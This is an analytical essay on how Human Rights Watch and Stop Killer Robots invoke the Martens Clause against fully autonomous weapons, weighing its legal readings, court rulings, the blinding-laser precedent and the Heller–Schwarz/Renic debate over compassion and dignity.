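# The Martens Clause in the campaign by Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots against autonomous weapons

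## The Martens Clause and the two Human Rights Watch reports

The Martens Clause is a provision of international humanitarian law, the laws that limit how armed forces may fight in war. It protects people in cases that no treaty covers, through custom and two moral standards, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". States first adopted it in 1899. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch used it to argue against autonomous weapons, briefly in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and at length in *Heed the Call* (2018). Both reports call for a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibition adopted before the weapons are in use. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus.

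The modern wording of the clause is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It deals with cases "not covered" by the Protocol or any other treaty. In such cases international law still protects both civilians and combatants through general principles, whose sources are "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Established custom means customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a general practice because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds states with or without the clause, so if the clause adds anything, it must do so through the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience, neither of which it defines.

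### From occupied territory to weapons

The clause is named after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates were deadlocked over how much authority an occupying army may exercise over the local population. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out an occupier's rights and duties, but the lesser powers refused to codify parts of an earlier political declaration that they thought protected civilians too little. Martens proposed a paragraph for the preamble stating that, until states issued a fuller code, "populations and belligerents" would remain protected by international law as it resulted from the usages of "civilized nations", the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". People who took up arms against an occupier could then argue that these principles covered them even if the treaty's articles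 did not. This compromise broke the deadlock, according to the usual account, which Human Rights Watch follows.

Rotem Giladi rejects that story in *The Enactment of Irony* (2014). In lines that Human Rights Watch quotes in a footnote, he describes Martens's answer to Belgium's objections as "anything but conciliatory" and as "power politics veiled by humanitarian rhetoric", meant to promote rules on occupation that suited an expanding Russian empire. He argues that the clause gradually came to stand for the opposite of its first use. Human Rights Watch attributes this view to a minority of scholars. If correct, Giladi's history discredits the clause's origins but does not affect the texts that states adopted afterwards. It is more awkward for Human Rights Watch that, in both histories, the 1899 dispute concerned people under occupation, especially armed resisters, and the clause did not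 enter the law as a test for weapons.

The Martens Clause came to apply to weapons in stages. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeat it in their articles on withdrawal, so a state that leaves a convention is still bound by the general principles. Additional Protocol I moved it to an opening article on general principles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, explained in its commentary that no code is ever complete and that the principles should apply to any new situation or technology. Most treaties that prohibit a weapon, from the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 onwards, echo the clause in their preambles, as does the CCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception. A preamble creates no binding rules, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, but it can guide how lawyers read the rest of a treaty.

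### *Losing Humanity* and the campaign

Human Rights Watch investigates abuses around the world and presses governments over them. It produced both reports with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both institutions, was the main author each time. She still speaks for Human Rights Watch on the subject, and its *Killer Robots* page lists a statement she gave to a CCW consultation in January 2026.

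*Losing Humanity* came out in November 2012, a month after a group of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition at first, through Mary Wareham of its arms division, who held the role until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* profile. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, the campaign is now a registered association in Geneva with more than 300 member organisations, up from 75 in 2018. Its executive director is Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the ICRC in January 2025. Human Rights Watch still holds one of the twelve seats on the steering committee.

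The term "fully autonomous weapon" comes from these reports, but its definition changed between 2012 and 2018. In 2012 Docherty classified robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the robot fires only on command. A human "on the loop" supervises the robot and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", the robot acts without any human input. The term "fully autonomous weapon" covered out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons with too little supervision to matter. By 2018 Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". That phrase means the degree of human involvement in a use of force that the campaign wants the law to require, and its exact content remains in dispute.

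*Losing Humanity* bases its case against such weapons mostly on existing rules. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to carry out a weapons review, a legal check of any new weapon, and Docherty in effect ran one in advance. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Docherty gives the example of a frightened mother near a soldier, running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier would understand the scene, but a machine might register one person running toward it and two armed ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Docherty doubted that software could keep that judgement up to date over a city, where a school bus might drive into view. Military necessity limits force to what is needed to defeat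 the enemy, so a sentry robot would have to work out whether an intruder it had shot once still posed a threat. Separately, she argued that if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, there would be no fair and effective way to hold the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself responsible.

The Martens Clause gets a short introduction in the chapter on weapons reviews and two paragraphs after the three rules of war, which contain little argument. Docherty observed that experts and laypeople held strong opinions about autonomous weapons. She conceded that there was "no consensus", but wrote that a large number of people found the idea shocking and that states should take their view into account. Her evidence was one survey, which had been conducted with the help of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who supported the development of these weapons.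 Arkin reported that more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in open warfare or covert operations. Human Rights Watch called such evidence "anecdotal" and acknowledged that it might not create binding law.

A finding of public unease carries some weight when a supporter of the technology reports it, but the sample gives much less reason to rely on it. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin describe an online questionnaire for a US Army Research Office project, which closed in October 2007. They advertised the questionnaire in robotics newsletters, at robotics conferences, in online discussion groups and through the press, and most participants had to request a link. Of the 517 responses, 430 were usable. Of those, 234 came from people with experience in robotics research and only 116 from the "general public", meaning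 people with no background in robotics, policymaking or the military. Moshkina and Arkin warned that the participants had selected themselves and did not fully represent the target population, and they provided statistical analysis only for the roboticists.

The answers also depended on the wording of the questions. Participants rated a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. One set of questions named roles, such as sentry or reconnaissance, and stipulated that the robot followed the same rules of engagement as a soldier. On average, 51 percent accepted the autonomous robot in these roles and 85 percent accepted the soldier. Another set named situations and mentioned taking human life, which lowered acceptance of both, to 33 percent for the autonomous robot and 68 percent for the soldier. The gap between human and machine hardly changed (34 points in the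 first set, 35 in the second). The preference for a human over a machine therefore looks stable, but whether a majority opposes the machine depends on how the question is asked. The survey may also understate the opposition. Of the people who left the questionnaire incomplete, the largest group stopped just where the questions about soldiers and robots in lethal roles began, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable.

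### *Heed the Call* and its five premises

Six years later Docherty and her co-writers gave the clause 46 pages. *Heed the Call* appeared in August 2018, in time for a CCW expert meeting, and urged the parties to agree that November on a mandate to negotiate a ban by the end of 2019. Human Rights Watch does not number the steps of its argument, but the chapters follow this order:

1. No treaty specifically covers fully autonomous weapons.
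2. Where specific treaty law is missing, the Martens Clause makes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience legally relevant.
3. Fully autonomous weapons fail the principles of humanity, which require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity.
4. They also fail the dictates of public conscience, the shared moral guidelines that show in the opinions of the public and of governments.
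5. Only a ban on development, production and use complies with the clause.

The treaty gap in premise 1 remains. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the parties settled on elaborating an "instrument" whose legal status they left open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, gives a similar account of the meeting of the convention's 128 parties. It is less clear whether a missing treaty makes this a case "not covered". Human Rights Watch's main argument in 2012 was that distinction, proportionality and military necessity do cover these weapons and rule them out. That argument is consistent with calling the case "not covered" only if "covered" means something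 like "addressed specifically". Human Rights Watch reads the term this way, holding that the existing rules apply, but in general terms.

Premise 2 requires only that the clause be "legally relevant", which lawyers can accept whether they think it can outlaw a weapon by itself or merely refers back to customary law.

The 2012 report listed compassion among the "non-legal" protections for civilians. A soldier facing a child with a gun, for example, might remember his own children and hold fire, though the law would let him shoot. In premise 3, the 2018 report makes compassion part of what the principles of humanity demand, and so, through the clause, part of the legal assessment. Both reports make the same observation about robots, and only its legal standing has changed. The 2018 report also adds dignity, which the 2012 passage on the clause does not mention, as a standard that a machine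 would fail even if it protected life adequately.

The evidence for premise 4 grew from a single survey to a collection of polls, expert letters and government statements.

Premise 5 needs more support than the earlier premises provide. A clause that protects people in war does not obviously cover the development of a weapon that has yet to harm anyone, and a rule that kept the weapons away from civilians might seem to address much of the concern. Human Rights Watch replied that combatants have dignity too, and that weapons in national arsenals would probably spread to actors with no regard for human suffering. The second reply is a prediction about proliferation and does not depend on the clause. Stop Killer Robots now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". This need not contradict a ban on fully autonomous weapons, since "autonomous weapons systems" can include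 weapons that stay under human control, but it adds regulation, which the 2018 recommendations did not include.

*Heed the Call* makes a firmer claim in its summary than *Losing Humanity* does. The summary of *Losing Humanity* says that fully autonomous weapons "would likely contravene" the clause, while its chapter on compliance says they "might contravene" it and its chapter on weapons reviews says the clause "may also be relevant". The summary of *Heed the Call* says the weapons "would contravene" the clause, with no qualifier, and applies this to both moral standards. Its later chapters are more cautious, with the background chapter referring to a "likelihood" and the chapter on public conscience to "serious concerns". The firmer summary came from the larger body of declared opposition and a fuller reading of what humanity requires, rather than from new technology, since Human Rights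 Watch still wrote in 2018 that the weapons did not exist.

Human Rights Watch became less certain of the clause's legal force even as it became more confident that autonomous weapons would violate it. In 2012 it said without qualification that the clause "prohibits weapons" at odds with public conscience. In 2018 it reported that experts disagree about the clause's legal significance, and relied on the narrower position that the clause gives states, at a minimum, factors to consider. The word "contravene" in the later summary is therefore odd, since a state can consider a factor and still decide against it, but cannot lawfully override a prohibition that way.

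## Whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful

Suppose a fully autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, caused no excessive civilian harm and complied with every applicable treaty and customary rule. Whether the Martens Clause could still make it unlawful depends on what kind of provision the clause is. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, observed that the clause has "no accepted interpretation". Three readings matter for Human Rights Watch's argument.

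On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that custom still binds states on matters treaties don't cover. Britain argued for this reading before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, when the General Assembly asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but argued that the clause could not make them unlawful either. In its view, anyone who thought them unlawful had to point to a customary rule against them, and a state was free to act unless a rule prohibited it. The imagined weapon is therefore lawful on this reading.

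Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and judge, read the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. In a 2000 article that Human Rights Watch quotes, he wrote that rules of humanitarian law should, in case of doubt, be interpreted to fit "general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience". On this reading, a weapon that clearly complies with every other rule is still lawful, but when a vague rule leaves a weapon's legality in doubt, the clause makes that rule stricter.

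On the widest reading, the clause is an independent source of law, so a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful even if it breaks no other rule. Human Rights Watch cites two authorities that suggest this. In the Krupp judgment of 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and described its three standards as a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover. In 2006, the ICRC wrote in its guide to weapons reviews that a weapon not covered by existing rules would be contrary to the clause if the weapon in itself contravened the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Both authorities give limited support, because the Krupp tribunal was trying industrialists for plunder and forced labour and did not rule on any weapon, and the ICRC acknowledged in 2018 that lawyers still debate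 whether the clause is a binding yardstick or "rather an ethical guideline".

Only the widest reading supports the flat claim in the summary of *Heed the Call* that fully autonomous weapons "would contravene" the clause.

### What "not covered" means

The clause applies to cases "not covered" by treaties. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to *Losing Humanity*, Schmitt and Thurnher of the US Naval War College argued that weapons now rarely present such cases. They called the clause a "failsafe mechanism" for gaps in the law, which lawyers need not apply every time they assess a weapon. States have filled many of those gaps since 1899. A "rich fabric of treaty law" now governs weapons, made up of the general rules in Additional Protocol I and specific restrictions on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions. A state bound by those restrictions would still have to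 obey them if it mounted the munitions on an autonomous system. Customary rules have also multiplied. They concluded that the chance of a future weapon satisfying all these rules and still failing the clause had become "exceptionally low".

This objection combines a claim about when the clause applies with a prediction about how often it would matter. The prediction may well be right for weapons in general, but it does little to weaken the argument from dignity, which concerns just such an exception, a machine that picks its targets lawfully and still, according to Human Rights Watch, wrongs the people it kills. Schmitt and Thurnher's discussion of the clause does not address dignity. And the treaties they list restrict what a weapon fires, whereas Human Rights Watch objects to a machine deciding when to fire.

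Human Rights Watch replied in 2018 that general rules are not law specific to autonomous weapons, which the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen.

The words "not covered" can mean something close to what Human Rights Watch takes them to mean, which is that no treaty names the weapon. The Krupp tribunal spoke of cases that "specific provisions" do not cover. The ICJ, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". General rules apply to all weapons, so if they counted as full coverage, no weapon could ever be "not covered", and it would be hard to see what the ICJ had in mind. But Human Rights Watch's version is too broad, because treaties don't name most new weapons, and the clause would therefore apply even to a new model of rifle.

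A better test is whether the existing rules leave a legal question about the weapon unanswered. They leave open whether a human being must make the decision to kill, because distinction and proportionality are about who gets hurt in an attack. Premise 1 therefore holds under this test, but most of Human Rights Watch's 2012 case against the weapons falls outside the clause, because existing rules already cover what follows if a robot cannot recognise a civilian.

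Russia made a broader objection in the nuclear weapons case, arguing that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code of war and made the clause redundant. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* raises a similar doubt, since the 1899 text presents the clause as a stopgap "until a more complete code" exists. Ticehurst replied to Russia that the same treaties restate the clause, and that the 1977 conference moved it from the draft preamble into an article. The 1977 wording also omits the phrase about a more complete code.

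### Whether two of the three terms are redundant

Premise 1 does little to help Human Rights Watch if Britain was right, because only customary law would then apply where treaty law has a gap. The United States takes a similar view. A 1997 report on American practice, which Meron (2000) cites in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*, describes the clause as recognising that older customary rules remain valid and that custom may produce new ones. In 2015, during the debate over autonomous weapons, the US government said that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

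Human Rights Watch replies that this reading accounts for only one of the clause's three terms, established custom, and makes the other two, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, redundant. Lawyers normally try to give every word of a text some meaning. Human Rights Watch takes this rule from a 1934 opinion by Dionisio Anzilotti, a judge on the ICJ's predecessor, who wrote that one should "not lightly admit" that a legal text contains superfluous words.

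Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, strengthens the reply. The version of the clause in its preamble mentions humanity and public conscience but not custom. Hayashi (2008) explains in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity* that the drafters apparently thought states had too little practice in regulating civil wars for custom to have formed. If the clause only referred to custom, this version would have no content. Germany's military manual, which Meron quotes, also goes further than Britain did. Citing the clause, it warns that an act is not necessarily permissible just because neither treaty nor custom expressly prohibits it. Switzerland took the same position on autonomous weapons in a 2017 paper for the CCW.

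Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented from the ICJ's 1996 opinion, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. The majority had accepted that the clause is itself a customary rule. A rule has to regulate conduct, and Shahabuddeen could not see what conduct this one regulated if it only reminded states of rules that existed without it. He also noted that Belgium had opposed some of the draft articles in 1899 but voted for them once the conference adopted Martens's declaration. He inferred that the delegates thought the declaration gave the protection that the articles lacked. That inference depends on the usual history of the conference, and Giladi's account of Martens brushing Belgium's objections aside weakens it.

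The redundancy argument is a good objection to the reminder reading, but it does not establish that the clause is an independent source of law, because Cassese's reading also gives all three terms a function. The British jurist Christopher Greenwood objected to the widest reading, arguing that "the public conscience" is too vague to support a separate rule and that the idea had attracted little support.

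Ticehurst took a more favourable view, arguing that if law comes only from treaties and custom, the military powers can block a ban on any weapon they own by refusing to sign the treaty and objecting to the custom. In his view, the clause brings in natural law, a moral law that binds states whether or not they consent, and the public conscience is an objective way to find out what that law requires. This is a reason to want the clause to be an independent source of law, but it is not evidence that the states which adopted it agreed to be bound that way. The military powers in the nuclear weapons case plainly did not think they had.

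Ticehurst also doubted that the principles of humanity add much. He took them to prohibit force beyond what a military purpose requires, which the doctrine of military necessity already does. If he is right, Human Rights Watch needs a broader account of humanity than the traditional one, or its legal case rests almost entirely on public conscience.

### What courts have done with the clause

The ICJ had its best opportunity to use the clause against a weapon in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It declared that the clause's continuing applicability was "not to be doubted". As Hayashi describes the opinion, the court then used the clause to affirm that humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons. This matters because Britain and France made reservations excluding nuclear weapons from Additional Protocol I, but custom still binds both states. The court did not hold that the clause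 outlawed nuclear weapons. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), it found that their use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

Nuclear weapons had drawn much formal condemnation by then. In 1983, for example, the General Assembly condemned nuclear war "resolutely, unconditionally and for all time" as contrary to human conscience. Shahabuddeen thought such resolutions showed what the public conscience required, but he was in the minority. Advocates who wanted a court to outlaw autonomous weapons under the clause would be asking it to go further than the ICJ did on nuclear weapons.

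Cassese had a chance to apply his own reading as a judge when he presided over the trial chamber in *Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000) at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The case concerned an attack by Bosnian Croat forces on Muslim civilians in and around the village of Ahmići in April 1993. In a passage on the ICRC's *Charges* page, the judges rejected the idea that humanity and conscience had become "independent sources of international law", because international practice contradicted it. But they held that lawyers must consult both standards whenever a rule is not "sufficiently rigorous or precise".

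The judges gave the example of a series of attacks on military targets, each of which harms civilians and falls in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. They suggested that the attacks might be unlawful taken together. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who let an autonomous weapon carry out a long series of borderline strikes, but it would make the pattern of attacks unlawful, not the weapon itself.

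The chamber also used the clause to identify customary law. The judges held that under pressure from the demands of humanity or public conscience, states' belief that the law requires something could count for much more than their practice, even where practice was "scant or inconsistent". On this basis they found a customary ban on reprisals against civilians in combat zones. Hayashi lists Cassese and Meron among the method's defenders, who argue that humanitarian needs should count before they have become custom. Critics replied that no precedent supported the method and that some states openly denied the rule it produced. The outcome did not depend on the method, since Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified treaties that prohibited such reprisals.

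The method requires states to believe that the law already forbids the weapon. A government that calls for a new treaty on autonomous weapons may well believe that existing law does not forbid them. This makes the method less suitable than it first appears for a campaign that has many sympathetic governments and no state practice to cite.

Kupreškić and Cassese's article are also less independent of each other than they seem when cited together. In the article, Cassese reviewed how states and courts had used the clause and noted that most states in the nuclear weapons case had hinted, "either implicitly or in a convoluted way", that it created new sources of law. The Kupreškić judgment dismissed that position in a sentence.

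Hayashi's own survey covers the ICJ and the ICTY, mostly from the 1990s onwards. The courts most often used the clause as Britain favours, to affirm custom. In the Hadžihasanović case, for example, the defence argued that commanders in a civil war had no duty to punish their subordinates' crimes, because Additional Protocol II does not mention one. The ICTY judges cited the clause to show that a treaty does not permit something merely by failing to mention it, and found the duty in custom. So the clause has a practical use in court even on the reminder reading, though that use does not require all three of its terms.

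In Hayashi's survey, the ICJ's 1986 judgment in a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States comes closest to treating the clause as an independent source of law. The court applied basic humanitarian rules as "fundamental general principles" and cited the clause where it would normally have examined state practice. Hayashi thinks the court may have treated the clause as a source of law in its own right, both here and in parts of the 1996 opinion. But the court also referred to custom in both cases, and it did not use the clause to create a new prohibition on a weapon in either one.

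An older Japanese case, *Shimoda* (1963), comes closer to condemning a weapon on principle. The Tokyo District Court held that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been unlawful. *Back to the Future* (Newton, 2015) quotes the court's reasoning that the use of a new weapon can be illegal without an express ban if it is contrary to the principles on which existing rules are based. This is similar in spirit to the Martens Clause, though the quoted passage does not mention it. The court reasoned from existing rules, and it ruled on two past attacks.

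None of these courts banned a weapon based on the clause alone, and Hayashi's survey contains no such case. Human Rights Watch therefore has no judicial precedent for applying the widest reading of the clause to a weapon. This does not prove that a court never could, since courts seldom get to rule on whether a weapon is lawful.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Human Rights Watch has a diplomatic precedent. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which preemptively banned blinding laser weapons. According to *Heed the Call*, the clause helped to justify the ban.

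The ICRC held expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989 to 1991. At the last one, its lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that states may restrict a weapon for policy reasons, and that in doing so they should pay particular attention to the Martens Clause's criteria. Another participant took "public conscience" to mean what people see as inhumane or socially unacceptable. The ICRC then ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. At the CCW conference in 1995, the UN Development Programme called the lasers "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity", and Human Rights Watch called them inhumane. Chile hoped the conference could prevent inhumane technologies before anyone had to remedy the misery they caused.

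On this evidence, the clause did not outlaw the lasers. Doswald-Beck presented it as a guide to policy, and Chile spoke of a future prohibition. The European Parliament made the clearest statement that the lasers already violated the clause, declaring that deliberate blinding contravened custom, humanity and public conscience. But it did so in December 1995, after the parties had adopted Protocol IV, in a resolution urging states to ratify it. States sometimes write a treaty to confirm what the law already requires, so Protocol IV does not by itself prove that the lasers were lawful before it. However, Human Rights Watch cites no government that refrained from building the lasers because it thought the clause forbade them.

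Human Rights Watch concludes that CCW states "have a history of applying the Martens Clause to controversial weapons". This overstates its evidence, in which nearly all the language of humanity and conscience comes from the ICRC, UN agencies, advocacy groups and the European Parliament. Chile is the only state it quotes from the negotiations, and Chile's remark does not mention the clause. It is safer to conclude only that advocates appealed to the clause's moral standards and that states then agreed to a ban. It is hard to tell from this history how much the appeal contributed, because Human Rights Watch was one of the organisations that made it.

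Another weakness of the comparison with autonomous weapons is that blinding lasers are one specific type of weapon, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the difference makes a ban more urgent, but it also makes a ban harder to justify in the same way. A laser designed to blind people does the same objectionable thing every time it works as intended. An autonomous weapon might attack a crowded street or an unmanned radar station, and the moral objection to attacking the radar station is much less obvious.

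### The weaker claim

*Heed the Call* falls back on the position that the clause "at a minimum" gives states factors to consider when they assess new weapons, and the laser history fits that position. The ICRC made a similar point in 2018, writing that, whatever the clause's legal force, considerations of humanity and public conscience have "triggered the negotiation of specific treaties" on weapons.

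Human Rights Watch sometimes presents this minimum as a legal duty, as when it describes the clause as a "legal obligation on states to consider moral issues". That is a stronger claim than the minimum, because on the British reading the clause adds no considerations to those already in custom. The claim therefore holds only if the redundancy argument succeeds. Even then, not all states act as if they had such a duty. Under the US Air Force's instructions for weapons reviews, which Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce, reviewers consider whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The instructions include no question about humanity or public conscience.

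More recent scholarship has not settled which reading is right. Writing in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series*, which grew out of a September 2025 workshop, Paulina Rob of the University of Cologne argues that on all the main readings the clause is a "secondary norm", a rule about how to find, interpret or create other rules. She observes that scholars who treat it as a direct standard of conduct seldom specify what it requires. She also notes that the ICRC left it out of its 2005 study of customary law because the clause's content was not developed in enough detail.

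Rob's distinction applies to autonomous weapons, though she is not writing about them. If the clause is a tool for arriving at rules, a weapon can violate only a rule reached by using it. Human Rights Watch would then have to state that rule and show that humanity or public conscience supports it.

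## Compassion, judgement and dignity, and the campaign's religious allies

In Human Rights Watch's account of the principles of humanity, humane treatment requires compassion, which gives someone a motive to spare others, and legal and ethical judgement, which tells them how. Respect for life means killing as few people as possible. Respect for dignity means that anyone who kills must first understand what a life is worth and what its loss means. This account is much broader than the traditional one that Ticehurst gave, but some of the added breadth has a weak legal basis. For example, the definition of compassion as a "stirring of the soul" comes from a Red Cross commentary on the movement's own values.

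Progress in AI threatens the claim about judgement more than those about compassion and dignity. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that the weapons would run on "pre-programmed algorithms", and that no programmer could foresee every situation in a war. It cited the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who had reviewed attempts to build ethical robots and found that the robots worked only in constrained environments. But a system that learns from examples does not need a programmer to list each case in advance. The remaining question is whether the system is reliable, which tests could in principle answer. Proportionality is harder to test, because the legal standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would do, and Human Rights Watch takes "reasonable" to include ethics, but testers could still compare a machine's answers with those of experienced commanders.

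If Human Rights Watch is right that no machine can feel, better software would not give a weapon compassion, but it might produce some of the same results. Human Rights Watch quotes the Red Cross lawyer Jean Pictet's view that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him is better than killing him. An engineer could try to program a weapon to follow that order. A weapon without compassion might therefore do well enough if compassion matters because it saves lives. But if compassion matters for its own sake, the argument becomes the one about dignity, which does not depend on how well the weapon performs.

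### Whether a weapon can have duties

In a footnote, Human Rights Watch defines an "actor" as an agent "charged with making moral decisions". It counts both human beings and fully autonomous weapons as actors, and says the Martens Clause requires all actors to comply with the principles of humanity.

This is a strange way to read a treaty, because states adopted the clause and the laws of war bind states and the people who fight for them. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that to speak of machines deciding to kill is to treat them as human. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, such as an instruction to fire if a camera image matches a database with more than 95 percent probability and otherwise to keep searching. The people who chose the rule and switched the weapon on made the decision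 to kill. The footnote is also difficult to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's own argument that nobody can meaningfully hold a robot responsible, since it is hard to see how something could owe a duty of humanity and yet never be answerable for breaching it.

Human Rights Watch could drop the footnote and put the duty on the commander. The question would then be whether a commander acts inhumanely by sending a machine to find and kill people when it cannot weigh lives. Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue along these lines in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller. They say that critics need not believe a machine decides as a human does, because their concern is that it takes over a role that has until now rested on human judgement. Schwarz and Renic both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns against these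 weapons.

With this repair, the violation is no longer automatic, because commanders and programmers can feel compassion and exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch would have to show that their judgement comes too early, or too far from the target, to count.

In a 2018 paper that Heller quotes, the ICRC observed that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and so arguably does not apply their intent to each attack. Heller answers that armed forces have long used weapons and tactics like this. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine, which the US laid in deep water during the Cold War, detected Soviet submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close. Soldiers also fire into areas where they suspect the enemy is hiding, without knowing whom they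 will hit.

Schwarz and Renic reply that the torpedo and the mine detect a narrow class of object, while the systems that worry critics will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They add that a soldier firing into a wood still understands what it means to kill someone there. Heller's examples show that an attack is not inhumane merely because the attacker does not know the exact target. The examples are less relevant to a machine that selects people by their appearance or behaviour, because submarines, unlike people, are almost never civilian.

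### The evidence about humane soldiers

Human Rights Watch also claims that "empirical research" demonstrates an innate resistance to killing in most people, and that this resistance protects life beyond what the law demands. Its main source is *On Killing*, a 1995 book by Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger. Grossman relied heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who reported that only 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat in the Second World War.

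Marshall said he had questioned about 400 companies immediately after they fought. The historian Roger Spiller examined his records and concluded, in a passage that History News Network quotes, that this systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention". Marshall's assistants could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired, and his surviving notebooks contain no sign of the statistics.

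Heller's evidence on this point is not much better. He accepts that soldiers have a resistance to killing, but he cites *Heed the Call* for it, so his agreement adds no independent evidence. He then argues that training and the instinct to survive overcome this resistance, and that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill when the law allows. His footnote supports a weaker claim, that 90 percent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy, and its source is a chapter about military robots. Nobody in this exchange has good evidence of how many soldiers are reluctant to kill, though many may well be. Grossman himself thought that modern armies had learned to train the reluctance away, which would make it a poor safeguard.

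Heller's broader case against the humane soldier does not depend on that figure. He argues that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion also has little influence on a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet. Soldiers also kill civilians on purpose, out of anger, prejudice or obedience. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which troops admitted committing or seeing a "staggering" number of war crimes. Heller suggests that engineers could build a weapon not to attack any target it had identified as civilian, whatever its orders. But a government planning a massacre could leave that restriction out, and would no longer have to worry that some of its soldiers might refuse to take part.

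Heller also questions whether mercy towards enemy soldiers is always good. At Anzio in spring 1944, a group of British soldiers saw a German wandering about, unaware of the danger, and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The law allowed them to shoot him, because a soldier may kill an enemy combatant at any time unless the enemy has surrendered or is captured, wounded or otherwise out of the fight. Heller concludes that sparing such an enemy is an ethical choice that neither treaty nor customary law requires.

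That does not fully refute Human Rights Watch's position, because the Martens Clause is supposed to add something where treaties and custom do not apply. But if the clause made compassion a legal requirement, a human soldier who shot a lawful target without compassion would also violate it, which nobody in the debate seems to believe.

### The replies to Heller

Schwarz and Renic deny that the case against the weapons "hinges" on soldiers being good. They argue that the law of war developed around flawed human beings and assumes that a human will understand and answer for each act of violence. They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. To show how well software recognises things, he cited a Chinese company's figure of 94.78 percent accuracy at sorting photographs of consumer goods. For spotting guns, he relied on a promotional video for a product meant for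 shopping malls and hotels. They point to the US military's Project Maven as a more realistic example, where a human could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour.

Heller (2025) makes the claim more modest in his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He concedes that a human would have to judge a case like Human Rights Watch's example of children with toy guns. If machines never meet the standard, he writes, he will "happily" join the campaign. He thinks his critics should say in return whether they would accept machines that turned out to kill fewer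 civilians.

The challenge is fair, and Schwarz and Renic do not answer it clearly in their essay. In some passages they predict that the machines will perform badly, and in others they hold that comparing machines with soldiers makes no sense. Only the second position can support a permanent objection, but anyone who takes it has to accept that more civilians might die as a result.

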